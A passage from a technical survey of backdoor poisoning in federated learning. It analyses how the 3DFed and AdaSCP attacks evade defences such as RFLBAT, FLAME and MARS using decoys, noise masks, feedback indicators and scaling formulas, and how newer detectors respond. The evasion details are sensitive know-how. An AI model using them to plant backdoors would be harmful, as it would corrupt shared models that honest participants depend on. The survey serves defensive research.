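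They then projected the training history onto two dimensions with t-SNE, a non-linear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The poisoned rounds were mixed in with the ordinary ones. However, each point stood for the global model in one round, after averaging had diluted any malicious updates, so the plot shows only that poisoned rounds were hard to pick out. RFLBAT compares individual clients within a round, which is easier.

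Zeng and colleagues also compared individual models with the latest global model. With non-IID data, the average cosine similarity was 0.746 for honest clients and 0.727 for backdoored ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The test included so few malicious models that only a large difference would have been significant.

In *Venomancer*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) claim that their attack withstands RFLBAT without decoys. By default, two of the ten clients in each round are malicious. The attack trains a noise generator much like IBA's, but the attacker can choose the target class when using the trigger. As with IBA, the noise may already work on a clean model, so a high ASR under RFLBAT would not prove that the malicious updates had passed the filter.

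### Removing outliers and projecting again

RFLBAT computes its projection only once, so the backdoored pair in the example stays hidden after the decoys are removed. If the server discarded the outliers and applied PCA again to the remaining 18 clients, the variance would be 0.89 along axis 1, 0.62 along axis 2 and zero along axis 3. The new plane would therefore consist of axes 1 and 2, and would show the backdoored pair at 2.5 on axis 2, well away from the honest clients.

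It works this well because the honest clients differ along only one axis. Suppose they also differ by ±0.9 on a fourth axis, with four clients for each combination of signs. Once the decoys are removed, the variance along axis 4 is 16 × 0.81 / 18 = 0.72, which exceeds the backdoor's 0.62. The second projection therefore keeps axes 1 and 4, and the pair are again at the centre of the plane. No outliers remain to be removed, so further repetition changes nothing.

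Ordinary variation between honest clients then hides the backdoor direction in place of the decoys. The original four attackers would still have been exposed in this version, because their variance of 1.0 exceeds both honest variances. Giving up two backdoored clients also reduces the variance along the backdoor direction enough for honest differences to hide it.

Repeated projection also depends on removing the decoys. If they are only 2.5 units long, each decoy's summed distance to the other clients is 2.3 times the median. A cut-off of four times the median would leave both decoys in the batch, so the second projection would be the same as the first.

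### Keeping more components

A third component would expose the pair in the original example, because axis 2 comes third when the decoys are present. The attacker could respond by putting its two decoys on separate axes. The decoys would then take up the first two components and axis 1 the third, so the pair would be almost completely hidden even with three components. But the decoys would no longer cancel in the average, so they would do the attacker more harm if the server accepted them.

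In general, the attacker needs decoys to fill every component that honest variation does not fill. If the server keeps more components, the attacker needs more decoys, which eventually leaves too few clients to carry the backdoor. But keeping more components also retains more of the honest variation. At 19 components, the server is using the full distances again, and a small shared shift is hard to see in them.

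*RoPE* (2024) describes a defence that combines PCA with expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating which group each point belongs to and re-estimating the groups. It compares different numbers of features and reports success against distributed backdoor attacks and some more elaborate ones. The number of features that works best against those attacks may not work best against decoys, because an attacker who knows the number can choose decoys to match.

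Rescaling the parameters is another way to limit a decoy's influence on the projection. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) includes a PCA check that collects local models over 80 rounds and scales the data to unit variance before projecting them. In the example, this would give all three axes a variance of 1, so the decoys would no longer have the highest variance. The attacker could restore their advantage by spreading each decoy over many parameters that change together. Even after rescaling, a hundred such parameters would have a combined variance of 100 along one direction.

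Collecting models over many rounds gives the server more points to compare, but Zeng and colleagues describe another problem this creates. Once the global model contains the backdoor, honest clients start training from it, so their models may resemble the malicious ones. The first malicious models, from before the backdoor had built up, may also resemble normal ones.

### Robust and trusted projections

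PCA is sensitive to decoys because variance uses squared distances, so a point ten times as far away counts a hundred times as much. Robust versions of PCA reduce the influence of extreme points, for instance by using the median distance from the centre to measure the spread along each axis. On axis 3 in the example, 18 of the 20 clients are at zero, so the median distance is zero and the decoys have no effect.

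But the same is true of axis 2, where 18 clients are also at zero, so the projection can leave out the two backdoored clients along with the two decoys. To detect what the projection leaves out, the server would have to measure how far each update lies from the space spanned by the robust components. In the example, this distance is 2.5 for the backdoored pair, 10 for the decoys and zero for the honest clients.

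The server could also calculate the components from updates it already trusts. Outside federated learning, *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) uses PCA to remove backdoor triggers from the measurements that a learned controller receives in a mobile phone network. With components calculated from trusted data, it recovered 99.9% of the controller's performance under one attack. When 10% of the data were contaminated, recovery under that attack fell to zero because the components included the poisoned directions.

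Even with trusted data, linear projection alone was not enough against three of the four kinds of attack tested. Some poison lay within the space spanned by the clean components, so projection did not remove it. A non-linear classifier could still detect all four kinds.

A federated server usually has no such trusted data. It could use updates accepted in earlier rounds, but some of those may have been malicious, and honest updates change as training progresses. Measuring how much of an update lies outside the trusted components can also fail to separate honest updates from backdoored ones. If honest updates are almost at right angles to one another, as in the system that Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied, components calculated from some clients' updates will capture very little of the others. Nearly all of a new honest update would then lie outside those components, as would nearly all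 of a backdoored one.

Evidence on how these defences cope with decoys is hard to find. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) tests RandEigen, which filters outlying gradient vectors during training, against an attack that inserts a backdoor by editing a model's parameters directly. The original attack edits a finished model, so in this test malicious clients instead edited the model they received at each training step and returned the resulting gradients. RandEigen neutralised the attack on MNIST. But every malicious client was trying to plant the backdoor, so removing the outliers also removed the attack. Against decoys, the result would depend on whether the filter also caught the less conspicuous updates they were protecting.

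## Feedback from the global model and attacks on layered defences

Getting past one check often makes another harder to pass. Noise masks make colluding updates less similar but increase their norms. Decoys hide a group of backdoored updates from a projection-based defence, but a distance check can detect the decoys. Multi-Krum can flag even an update with a very small norm as an outlier. Applying several checks together should therefore constrain the attacker more than applying any one of them alone.

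How much a second check helps depends on whether the attacker can adapt. If two checks each stop 70% of malicious updates independently, together they stop 91%. But an attacker that can find out how the checks respond will search for an update that passes both, and such updates must exist if honest clients are to pass. Against this attacker, extra layers can at most force the malicious updates so close to honest ones that the backdoor barely works.

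Layering defences also rejects more honest updates and takes the server more time. Two independent checks that each reject 10% of honest updates together reject 19%. Wan and colleagues timed one round on CIFAR-10 at 2.1 seconds for plain averaging, 28.9 for Multi-Krum, 39.2 for RFLBAT and 101.7 for DeepSight. Running those three defences one after another would take nearly three minutes a round.

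### FLAME and FLDetector

FLAME, published in 2022, combines three layers. It first clusters the updates by direction and keeps a cluster that contains more than half of the clients. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length for that round, so the threshold falls as honest updates become shorter. Finally, it adds Gaussian noise to the new global model to weaken any remaining backdoor. It estimates how much noise to add, aiming to remove backdoors without spoiling the main task.

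In tests by Wan and colleagues, FLAME rejected five of the 16 honest updates in a round along with the four malicious ones. The majority rule explains this, because FLAME must keep a cluster of at least 11 of the 20 updates, and it kept exactly 11.

This rule can also help an attacker. If all four malicious updates get into a cluster of 11, the attacker supplies 36% of the updates in the average, compared with 20% when the server has no defence.

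In FLDetector, also from 2022, the server predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags the client if its updates differ from the predictions over several rounds. For example, if a client has changed one parameter by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in successive rounds, the server might predict a change of about 0.5 next. A change of 0.52 would be close enough, but 1.4 would count against the client.

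FLDetector assumes that malicious updates are less consistent over time than honest ones. In principle, it complements the other checks, because an attacker who keeps changing methods to pass them should send less consistent updates.

### How an indicator works

3DFed is designed to pass several checks without the attacker knowing which ones the server uses. *3DFed* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023) criticises earlier attacks for requiring too much information about the system and for optimising a single objective. Its attacker combines a constrained loss, noise masks and decoys, and can adjust the settings of each between rounds. To adjust them sensibly, the attacker needs to know whether its last updates were accepted, but the server does not disclose this.

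To find out whether the server accepted an update, the attacker plants an indicator in it, which is a distinctive change to a parameter that ordinary training hardly moves. If the server accepts the update, a diluted version of that change appears in the next global model; otherwise, the parameter stays almost unchanged. A malicious client that receives the next global model can tell which happened by comparing it with the previous one.

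3DFed uses this feedback to adjust all three evasion techniques. An attacker cannot tell from a rejection which check the update failed, but one with several clients in a round could learn more by giving each client its own indicator and slightly different settings. If the server accepted the shorter updates and rejected the longer ones, the attacker would have reason to increase the penalty on distance. If it rejected only the decoys, the attacker would have little reason to change anything. Learning this way takes time, however, because each failed attempt uses up a round.

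### Using an indicator to choose a scale

Attackers can also use an indicator to learn how much weight the server gave an update. AdaSCP, the attack in *DataStealing* (Gan, Miao and Yang, 2024), uses this information to choose how much to enlarge malicious updates. It targets diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

In this scenario, the attacker has access to private images at an organisation that helps train a shared model, but cannot copy the images out. The attacker trains the model to reproduce particular images when the starting noise contains particular triggers, then recovers the images from outside once the server releases the finished model. Each trigger marks two of 225 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image, which gives 25,200 possible triggers.

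Gan and colleagues found that model replacement could plant thousands of these images under plain averaging. But distance-based defences detected the enlarged updates, and scaling them too much made the diffusion model's training collapse. AdaSCP therefore enlarges only the parameters that matter most for generating images, and adjusts the scale each round.

The attacker chooses the indicator from the less important parameters. The chosen parameter should have a very small gradient on clean data, so that honest clients hardly change it. Its second derivative should also be close to zero, so that changing it has little effect on the model's errors.

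Let θ be the small change that ordinary training would make to this parameter. The attacker sends k · θ instead, where k is a large number. If the server averages n updates with equal weights, and every other client changes the parameter by about θ, the global model changes there by

(k · θ + (n − 1) · θ) / n = θ · (1 + (k − 1) / n)

The attacker divides the observed change by θ to get f, then solves for n:

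n = (k − 1) / (f − 1)

For example, if k is 101 and the parameter has moved by 11θ, n is 100 / 10 = 10. The malicious update was one of ten in the average, so enlarging it tenfold would offset the dilution, as in model replacement. If the server has only halved the update's weight relative to the others, the same formula gives n = 19, because the malicious update now has a weight of 0.5 out of a total of 9.5.

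If the server rejects the update, f is close to 1 and the formula gives no sensible answer. AdaSCP treats any result that is negative, or more than twice the number of clients, as a rejection, and sets the target scale to zero. In simplified form, it then moves the current scale s part of the way towards the target:

s(new) = s + η · (target − s)

Here η is the attacker's step size. With η = 0.2, a scale of 5 and a target of 10, the next scale is 6. A rejection would then lower it to 4.8. Because the scale can swing between zero and the target under some defences, AdaSCP also records which scales the server accepted and rejected.

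Gan and colleagues report that this evades advanced distance-based defences. They studied a single attacker that knows how many clients take part, which an attacker in 3DFed's black-box setting does not know.

### What can disturb an indicator

The formula works only if the other clients change the marked parameter by about θ. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold when data are non-IID or when a client trains on backdoor data. They adjust the scale gradually to limit the damage.

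Suppose k is 11, and the other nine clients in a round of ten change the parameter by −θ on average. The global model then moves by (11θ − 9θ) / 10 = 0.2θ, so the formula gives 10 / (−0.8) = −12.5, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the server had rejected the update. With k = 1,001, the same honest updates give an estimate of 10.2, which is almost correct. A larger mark is therefore easier for the attacker to read, but it is also more unusual.

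Even a large indicator barely affects checks on the whole update. In the earlier example, honest training changed each of 2.7 million parameters by about 0.001, giving an update a squared length of about 2.7. An indicator of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to that. The server could instead look for parameters that only one client has changed substantially, but this would probably cause many false alarms in a language model, where some parameters change only if a client's text contains a particular word.

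Noise added by the server can hide the attacker's indicator. Averaging 20 updates reduces an indicator of 0.01 to 0.0005, which would be hard to read if the server then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. An attacker could place indicators in many parameters and average the readings, but the indicators would then be easier to notice.

A server that takes the median of each parameter would remove the mark almost completely, because one extreme value has very little effect on a median. The rest of the update might still influence the global model, so the attacker would again mistake acceptance for rejection. Clipping would instead make the attacker overestimate the number of clients. If the server halves the length of an update, it also halves the mark, and the formula gives roughly twice the true number. If the attacker then enlarged its next update, the server would only clip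 it more.

Secure aggregation offers no protection here, because the mark survives in the sum of the updates. But if the server samples clients at random, the attacker may have no client in the next round. It would then have to wait, and the later reading would include changes from other rounds.

### 3DFed against six defences

Wan and colleagues tested 3DFed independently while evaluating their own defence. They used 100 clients, and four of the 20 in each round were attackers. They set the Dirichlet parameter to 0.9, which they describe as 3DFed's recommended default.

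In the round where neither length nor PCA position distinguished the four malicious updates, their cosine similarity was about −0.08, both with one another and with honest updates. That is well inside the honest range, so the same updates looked ordinary on all three measures, which a layered defence is meant to prevent.

The attackers weakened their combined effect by making their updates look ordinary. Four updates of equal length with a pairwise similarity of −0.08 have an average only 44% as long as each one, whereas the average of four identical updates would be as long as each one.

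The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The first column of figures is for model replacement, and the other three are for 3DFed. A clean model would have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 10% here.

| Defence | ASR, model replacement | ASR, 3DFed | Malicious updates rejected, 3DFed | Honest updates rejected, 3DFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7 | 96.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum | 9.7 | 97.3 | 0 | 25.0 |
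| RFLBAT | 9.3 | 92.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| FLAME | 8.7 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 55.6 |
| FoolsGold | 9.7 | 96.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| FLDetector | 10.0 | 95.2 | 0 | 35.0 |
| DeepSight | 99.9 | 98.9 | 0 | 6.3 |

Five of the six defences stopped model replacement, but none stopped 3DFed. Multi-Krum removed four updates a round, all from honest clients. FLAME again kept 11 updates, but this time they included nearly all the malicious ones.

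With results this close to 100%, it is hard to tell whether such mistakes helped the attacker. The MNIST results show more clearly that a filter can be worse than no filter if it removes the wrong clients. 3DFed's ASR there was only 77.2% under plain averaging, but it rose to 85.1% under Multi-Krum, where malicious updates made up a quarter of those accepted, and to 91.4% under FLAME, where they made up 36%.

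These experiments tested 3DFed against one defence at a time, so it could adapt to each. They do not show whether it could evade all six at once. The closest they come to testing layered defences is with FLAME, which combines filtering, clipping and noise, and DeepSight, which filters updates and clips those that pass.

FLAME and DeepSight both kept 3DFed's ASR low in the CIFAR-100 results of Wan and colleagues, who nevertheless describe a third defence, which prunes suspicious parts of each model, as the only exception to the attack's consistently high success rates. FLAME rejected every malicious update, along with 31.25% of the honest ones, and kept the ASR to 1.0%, which is what a clean model would score with 100 classes. DeepSight kept it to 10.6%, although it rejected only 20% of the malicious updates. The ASR was 100% under Multi-Krum, RFLBAT and FoolsGold.

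FLAME also stopped 3DFed on CIFAR-10 when clients held nearly IID data, with a Dirichlet parameter of 10. It again rejected every malicious update and 31.25% of the honest ones, and the ASR was 9.7%. At parameters of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, it rejected at most 2.5% of malicious updates. This fits how FLAME works, because honest updates that point in similar directions form a majority cluster that excludes the attackers. That explanation does not cover the CIFAR-100 result, which came from non-IID data.

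FLDetector performed worst when the data were nearly IID, rejecting every honest update and accepting every malicious one. Wan and colleagues suggest that 3DFed changes its models less in this setting, so its updates stay closer to FLDetector's predictions. An attacker that always sends a small update may be easier to predict than an honest client. If so, the attacker could change its settings in response to feedback without looking inconsistent, as long as the changes stay small.

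### What an ordinary attacker achieves

Comparing 3DFed with model replacement may overstate the importance of 3DFed's techniques, because model replacement enlarges its updates, which makes them easy to detect. Dao and colleagues provide a useful comparison by testing the same six defences on CIFAR-10 against attackers that trained on images with a fixed trigger and sent their updates unscaled, with no masks, decoys or feedback. The figures below are percentages.

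| Defence | Malicious updates rejected | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 | 58.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 12.2 |
| RFLBAT | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| FLDetector | 20.0 | 51.9 |
| FLAME | 11.5 | 84.2 |
| DeepSight | 10.4 | 68.2 |
| FoolsGold | not measured | 86.5 |

FLAME accepted most of these malicious updates. Only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious, which implies that it discarded about four of the ten updates in each round and kept the smallest possible majority. The attack did better under FLAME than under plain averaging, much as 3DFed did on MNIST. An attacker may therefore be able to get past FLAME in a non-IID system without an indicator, as long as it does not enlarge its updates.

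In each of the five attacks that Dao and colleagues tried, FLDetector rejected 20% of the malicious updates, and 40% of the updates it rejected were malicious. Identical figures for such different attacks suggest that its decisions had little to do with the backdoor. Its failure against 3DFed is therefore weak evidence that 3DFed is sophisticated.

Multi-Krum is a better test. It rejected 83% of the ordinary malicious updates but none of 3DFed's on CIFAR-10, even though the server in both studies removed as many updates as there were attackers. The comparison is imperfect because Wan and colleagues had four attackers among 20 clients in every round, while Dao and colleagues usually had one or two among ten. Still, it suggests that 3DFed's techniques help malicious updates pass a distance check.

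The constrained loss may not be enough to explain this. In the earlier study of backdoor-critical layers, Multi-Krum detected an attack that used a simplified loss with only a distance penalty. Masks, decoys or feedback could account for the difference, but Wan and colleagues used the complete attack, so their results don't separate these effects. Researchers could measure the indicator's contribution by running 3DFed once with adaptive settings and once with the same settings fixed in advance.

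### The error in the DeepSight code

3DFed's results against DeepSight are in doubt. According to Dao and colleagues, 3DFed's code miscalculates the cluster distances that DeepSight uses, which greatly reduces the defence's ability to detect malicious updates. If those distances are wrong, colluders may end up in separate clusters, each with too few suspicious members for DeepSight to exclude it.

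This undermines the claim in *3DFed* that the attack evades DeepSight, as well as any later result that relies on the same code. The error does not directly affect the paper's claims about FoolsGold, FLAME, FLDetector and RFLBAT. In the ICLR 2026 version of their benchmark, Dao and colleagues say that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflate those attacks' reported performance.

It is unclear whether Wan and colleagues used the faulty function. They say they could not adapt 3DFed to the larger ImageNet dataset, partly because no compatible open-source code existed. This suggests that they used the released attack code for their other experiments, but they could have taken their DeepSight code from elsewhere.

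The DeepSight results look odd. The defence missed every malicious update under model replacement on all three datasets, although those updates were crude enough for most of the other defences to catch. In five of the nine combinations of dataset and attack, it rejected no malicious updates and exactly 6.25% of the honest ones, or one honest client in 16. Faulty distances or badly chosen thresholds could produce this pattern. DeepSight was not completely broken, since it rejected every malicious update from CerP, another constrained attack, on MNIST and 97.5% of them on CIFAR-100.

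A correct implementation of DeepSight might not have stopped 3DFed either. DeepSight rejected only 10.4% of ordinary malicious updates in tests by Dao and colleagues, but those tests usually had only one or two attackers per round. Li and colleagues found in their MNIST experiments that DeepSight catches a larger share when there are more colluders. Wan and colleagues had four attackers in every round, so a working DeepSight should have had a reasonable chance of finding them. The 98.9% ASR against DeepSight is therefore the least reliable 3DFed figure in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

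## Detectors that look for the backdoor itself

Most of the defences that 3DFed evaded compare updates with one another, and an attacker can change how its updates compare with the others without giving up the backdoor. Several newer defences instead try to measure something the backdoor needs in order to work, or a trace that training it leaves behind. MARS, which Wan and colleagues propose, is the clearest example.

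### The argument behind MARS

Wan and colleagues assume that the length, position and similarity of updates are only loosely tied to backdoors, so an attacker can imitate honest updates on all three. 3DFed does this successfully, which is good evidence for their assumption.

They conclude that a server should use a measure closely connected to the backdoor. They also assume, mostly implicitly, that an attacker who knows about the measure cannot bring it down to the level of honest models without weakening the backdoor. If this is false, the attacker can imitate honest models on the new measure too, and the backdoor will still work as well as before.

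Their measure, backdoor energy, is the average amount by which a neuron's output changes when the attacker adds the trigger to an input. This definition makes the implicit premise plausible, because a backdoor can only work if some neurons react to the trigger. But the server has neither the trigger nor the clients' data, so it has to estimate the energy from the model's parameters.

### Estimating a neuron's sensitivity

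The estimate uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function can magnify a difference between two inputs. Formally, it is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. For a neuron that computes a weighted sum, K is the length of its list of weights. Weights of (3, 4) give a constant of 5, so moving the input by one unit changes the output by at most 5.

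The trigger reaches a neuron through the earlier layers, and each of those can magnify the change by at most its own constant. This gives an upper bound:

energy of neuron k in layer l ≤ K(neuron k) · K(layer 1) · … · K(layer l − 1) · (average size of the trigger)

The factors after the first are the same for every neuron in a given layer of a given model, so Wan and colleagues drop them and use the neuron's own constant as its energy.

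This derivation has two gaps. First, the bound describes how strongly a neuron could react to some change in its input, so a neuron that responds sharply to wheels or wings may have a high constant too. Second, the dropped factors are equal within one model, but MARS compares neurons across models, whose earlier layers may differ. These differences may be small because all the clients start each round from the same global model, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that.

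The evidence for the measure is therefore experimental, and some of it suggests that the measure is not specific to backdoors. Wan and colleagues also tested MARS against two attacks that only try to damage the model. MARS rejected 80% of the clients that had trained on wrong labels and all of those using a stealthier method of disrupting training. A model can therefore have high energy without containing a backdoor, although Wan and colleagues present these results as a strength.

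### Comparing models

Only a few neurons are likely to carry a backdoor, so the server keeps the highest 5% of energies in each layer and joins them into one list per client. It then has to decide which lists are alike. An ordinary distance compares lists entry by entry, so it would treat two backdoored models as different if their high values were in different neurons.

Wan and colleagues illustrate this with lists of five numbers: (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2) for the backdoored models A and B, and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for the honest model C. The cosine distance in the table is one minus the cosine similarity.

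| Distance | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 6.16 | 5.48 | 6.16 |
| Cosine | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The closest pair is A and the honest model by Euclidean distance, but B and the honest model by cosine distance. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one list would have to move to match those in the other, regardless of order. For lists of equal length, the server can compute it by sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between corresponding values. Sorting gives (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) for A and (2, 2, 3, 5, 5) for B, so the gaps are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.4. Under this measure, the two backdoored models are by far the closest pair.

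Against CerP on CIFAR-10, MARS with the Wasserstein distance rejected every malicious update and no honest ones. When Wan and colleagues used the Euclidean distance instead, MARS rejected 35% of the malicious updates and 51% of the honest ones.

The server uses K-means to divide the clients into two clusters. If the cluster centres are less than 0.03 apart, it assumes there is no attack and accepts all clients. Otherwise it keeps the cluster with the lower energy, however few clients it contains.

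### Results against 3DFed

MARS rejected all of 3DFed's updates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It rejected 3.6% of honest updates on MNIST and none on the other two. On CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy was 85.1% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 9.9%, about what a clean model would score under the inclusive count that Wan and colleagues use. The results were equally good when they varied how uneven the clients' data was.

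MARS also separated attackers from honest clients perfectly at every attacker share tested, from 10% to 95%. At 95%, only one of the 20 clients in a round was honest, yet the global model reached 83.0% accuracy with an ASR of 11.4%. MARS took 6.6 seconds a round, far less than Multi-Krum or DeepSight, partly because it skips the fully connected layers.

These results are much better than those of the older defences, but 3DFed predates MARS. The attacker may learn from 3DFed's indicators that the server has rejected every update, but none of 3DFed's settings is designed to lower backdoor energy.

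### Lowering the energy

Wan and colleagues therefore tried an attacker who knows about MARS and adds a penalty on energy to the training loss:

loss = (error on clean and triggered images) + λ · (sum of the energies of all neurons)

With a penalty weight λ of 0.01 or less, MARS still rejected every malicious update. At 0.05 and 0.1, the malicious models had lower energy than the honest ones, so the server kept the wrong cluster and accepted every malicious update. It rejected 97.5% of honest updates at 0.05 and 99.4% at 0.1.

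This sabotaged the global model rather than giving the attacker a useful backdoor, and anyone testing the model on ordinary images would notice. Main-task accuracy fell to 10% and the ASR was 100%, which are the scores of a CIFAR-10 model that assigns every image to the target class. A heavy penalty on sensitivity makes a network react less to its input, so the malicious models had probably stopped telling images apart.

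This seems to support the premise that an attacker cannot lower the energy without damaging the backdoor. But the penalty pushed the energy of every neuron towards zero, whereas the attacker only needed the highest values in each layer to look like those of honest models. Wan and colleagues tested the premise only at two extremes. They report no penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.05, the range where an attacker would most want to be, and no penalty that stops once the energy reaches the level of honest models.

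Another reason for doubt is that MARS's estimate depends partly on how the parameters are arranged, as well as on what the network does. In many networks, a neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Halving such a neuron's incoming weights and bias while doubling its outgoing weights halves its constant but leaves the network's behaviour, including any backdoor, unchanged. The constants in the next layer rise in return, so this may not be enough to evade MARS.

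Wan and colleagues fixed this failure by having the server keep the larger cluster instead of the one with lower energy. MARS then rejected all malicious updates and no honest ones at every penalty weight, because the two groups still differed clearly, although the malicious updates now had the lower energy. All these runs had four attackers among 20 clients. The majority rule would presumably accept the attackers whenever they outnumbered honest clients, which is the case MARS was supposed to handle. Neither version has been shown to cope with a hostile majority that also lowers its energy. The majority rule also wouldn't help if the attacker matched the honest energies closely enough for the server to accept both clusters.

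In another of their experiments, the malicious clients used no penalty and changed only the fully connected layers, which MARS skips to save time. MARS accepted all of them and rejected every honest client, presumably because honest training had raised the energy in the layers it checked. The backdoor failed, with an ASR of 9.9%, and accuracy fell by only about 2.6 points compared with plain averaging. But the result shows that a client can get the lowest energy by leaving the checked layers unchanged. When MARS checked every layer, it rejected all the malicious updates, along with a quarter of the honest ones.

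### A test task planted by the server

BackdoorIndicator, which Songze Li and Yanbo Dai presented in 2024, uses a different property of backdoors. If someone trains a model on one backdoor and then on another with the same target class, the later training helps to preserve the earlier backdoor. The server can take advantage of this by planting a harmless task of its own. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with the indicators that 3DFed's attacker plants in its updates.)

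Before sending out the global model, the server trains it to assign some unrelated images to classes from the main task. For a model that classifies animals and vehicles, these might be pictures of traffic signs. Honest training should reduce the model's accuracy on these images, while training a backdoor towards one of the classes should help preserve it for that class. When clients return their models, the server measures each model's accuracy on the images class by class. It rejects any client whose accuracy for a class exceeds a threshold, and takes that class to be the attacker's target.

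*Coward* (2025) objects that networks often assign unfamiliar images to an arbitrary class with high confidence. An honest model that labels most traffic signs as trucks will score well on the signs the server had assigned to "truck", even if it has retained nothing from the server's training. The paper therefore bases its detector on collisions between backdoors instead of their coexistence. The bias it describes could explain why most of the updates BackdoorIndicator rejected in Dao and colleagues' A3FL test were honest.

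Wan and colleagues tested BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10 with two sets of images for the server's task. The figures are percentages.

| Attack | Server's images | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | Traffic signs | 97.5 | 0 | 9.3 |
| Model replacement | CIFAR-100 | 90.0 | 0 | 10.3 |
| CerP | Traffic signs | 37.5 | 0.6 | 71.9 |
| CerP | CIFAR-100 | 47.5 | 0.6 | 72.0 |
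| 3DFed | Traffic signs | 0 | 53.8 | 96.7 |
| 3DFed | CIFAR-100 | 0 | 17.5 | 97.9 |

BackdoorIndicator gave no protection against the 3DFed attack: it did not reduce the attack success rate below the 96.8% seen with plain averaging. It also rejected more than half of the honest updates on traffic-sign data.

Wan and colleagues suggest that BackdoorIndicator relies on an observation about ordinary backdoor training that does not hold when the attacker constrains the model. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a distance penalty keeps the malicious model close to the global one. That should help it retain the task the server planted and make it easier to detect. Noise masks might destroy that task, but these tests did not isolate their effect.

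### Several kinds of evidence

MARS and BackdoorIndicator each depend on one property of a backdoored model. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) propose FedMAST, a defence that collects many such signals. They assume that an attacker who suppresses one signal while keeping the backdoor working will shift the evidence to another, so a server that monitors enough signals should find it.

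The server calculates 22 features of each update, including its length, its direction, how the change is spread across layers and the shape of the weight changes. It judges each client in three ways:

- how far its features lie from the median of the current round
- how far they lie from those of updates it accepted in the past
- how unusual certain pairs of features are together

A client normally has to look suspicious in at least two of these ways before the server flags it. A separate test is enough by itself to flag a client. It checks each client for slow, consistent drift in how concentrated its weight changes are. If the round as a whole looks suspicious, the server takes the median of the accepted updates instead of their average.

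The pairs are meant to expose compensation. One pair combines an update's distance from past updates with the size of its change in a late layer, because an attacker might keep the total small by concentrating the backdoor in that layer. If the two features lie a and b typical deviations from the median, the score is √(a² + b²). Two features that are each 2.5 deviations out therefore score about 3.5, the same as one feature 3.5 deviations out and another at the median. The formula measures how unusual the pair is overall, but does not check whether the two features depart from their usual relationship.

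Subramanian and colleagues ran the 3DFed attack on CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients among the ten in each round. FedMAST rejected all the malicious updates and 9.8% of the honest ones. The ASR averaged 1.2% over the last 100 rounds, compared with 85.3% under FLAME. This ASR excludes images of the target class, so a clean model would also score about 1.2%. Across all six attacks in the main comparison, the ASR under FedMAST was between 0.9% and 2.6%.

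Each of the three main tests flagged every 3DFed update, so any one of them would have been enough to stop the attack. Combining the tests mattered against a 2025 attack that aligns each layer of a malicious update with honest updates. The drift test flagged 89% of those updates, and no other test flagged more than 1.8%. Without the drift test, the ASR rose from 1.2% to 24.1%.

The server also had a considerable advantage in the main tests because it started with records from 50 attack-free rounds. In a separate test of constrain-and-scale without these records, it accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, and the ASR reached about 20%, but it rejected all 98 that followed. Keeping a history also requires clients to have stable identities, so an attacker who can return under a new name is a problem, as with FoolsGold.

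Subramanian and colleagues report surprisingly high accuracy on CIFAR-10, 94% to 96% with a network of only 0.27 million parameters, while Wan and colleagues reached about 85% with the much larger ResNet-18 and equally uneven data. Starting from a partly trained model could explain the gap.

FedMAST's errors are concentrated on a few honest clients. Five of the 100 local datasets accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections, and the server rejected updates from those five 69% of the time. In the run that Subramanian and colleagues examined more closely, the clients rejected most often had a fairly ordinary mix of classes. Average accuracy hardly suffered, but a client that the server nearly always rejects contributes very little to the shared model.

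### The layers where clients disagree

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) uses the finding that some backdoors depend on a few critical layers, which attackers had already exploited. The server has no access to the trigger, so it cannot search for those layers as an attacker does. Instead, it compares the clients' updates layer by layer and selects the five layers where their directions differ most, on the premise that only malicious clients pull those layers towards the backdoor.

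Honest clients with different data may also disagree strongly in some layers, so layer criticality is less closely tied to the backdoor than its name suggests. The server clusters the clients on the selected layers and trusts the largest cluster, which must contain a majority. It then tries to identify clients it wrongly trusted or wrongly excluded, using a score that compares each client's model with the average and accumulates over rounds.

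Abacha and colleagues describe this score as high for honest clients and low for malicious ones, but their algorithm removes trusted clients with unusually high scores and readmits suspects with low ones. Very few malicious clients got through in their experiments, so probably the algorithm is correct and the description is reversed.

FedSurrogate keeps part of each rejected update. The server replaces the update's five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client, leaves the other layers unchanged, and gives the result a weight of 0.3 in the average. This is meant to preserve whatever the client learned about the main task, but it also leaves a detected attacker with some influence. If the server correctly identifies four attackers among 20 clients, they still supply 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 of a total weight of 17.2, or about 7%, in every unreplaced layer.

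In the experiments, all 20 clients took part in every round and four were malicious. The table compares FedSurrogate with FLAME on CIFAR-10, in percentages averaged over three attacks: ordinary backdoor training, the distributed backdoor attack and Neurotoxin.

| Defence | Main-task accuracy | ASR | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.1 | 81.9 | 0 |
| FLAME | 83.3 | 1.8 | 31.9 |
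| FedSurrogate | 87.7 | 1.8 | 7.5 |

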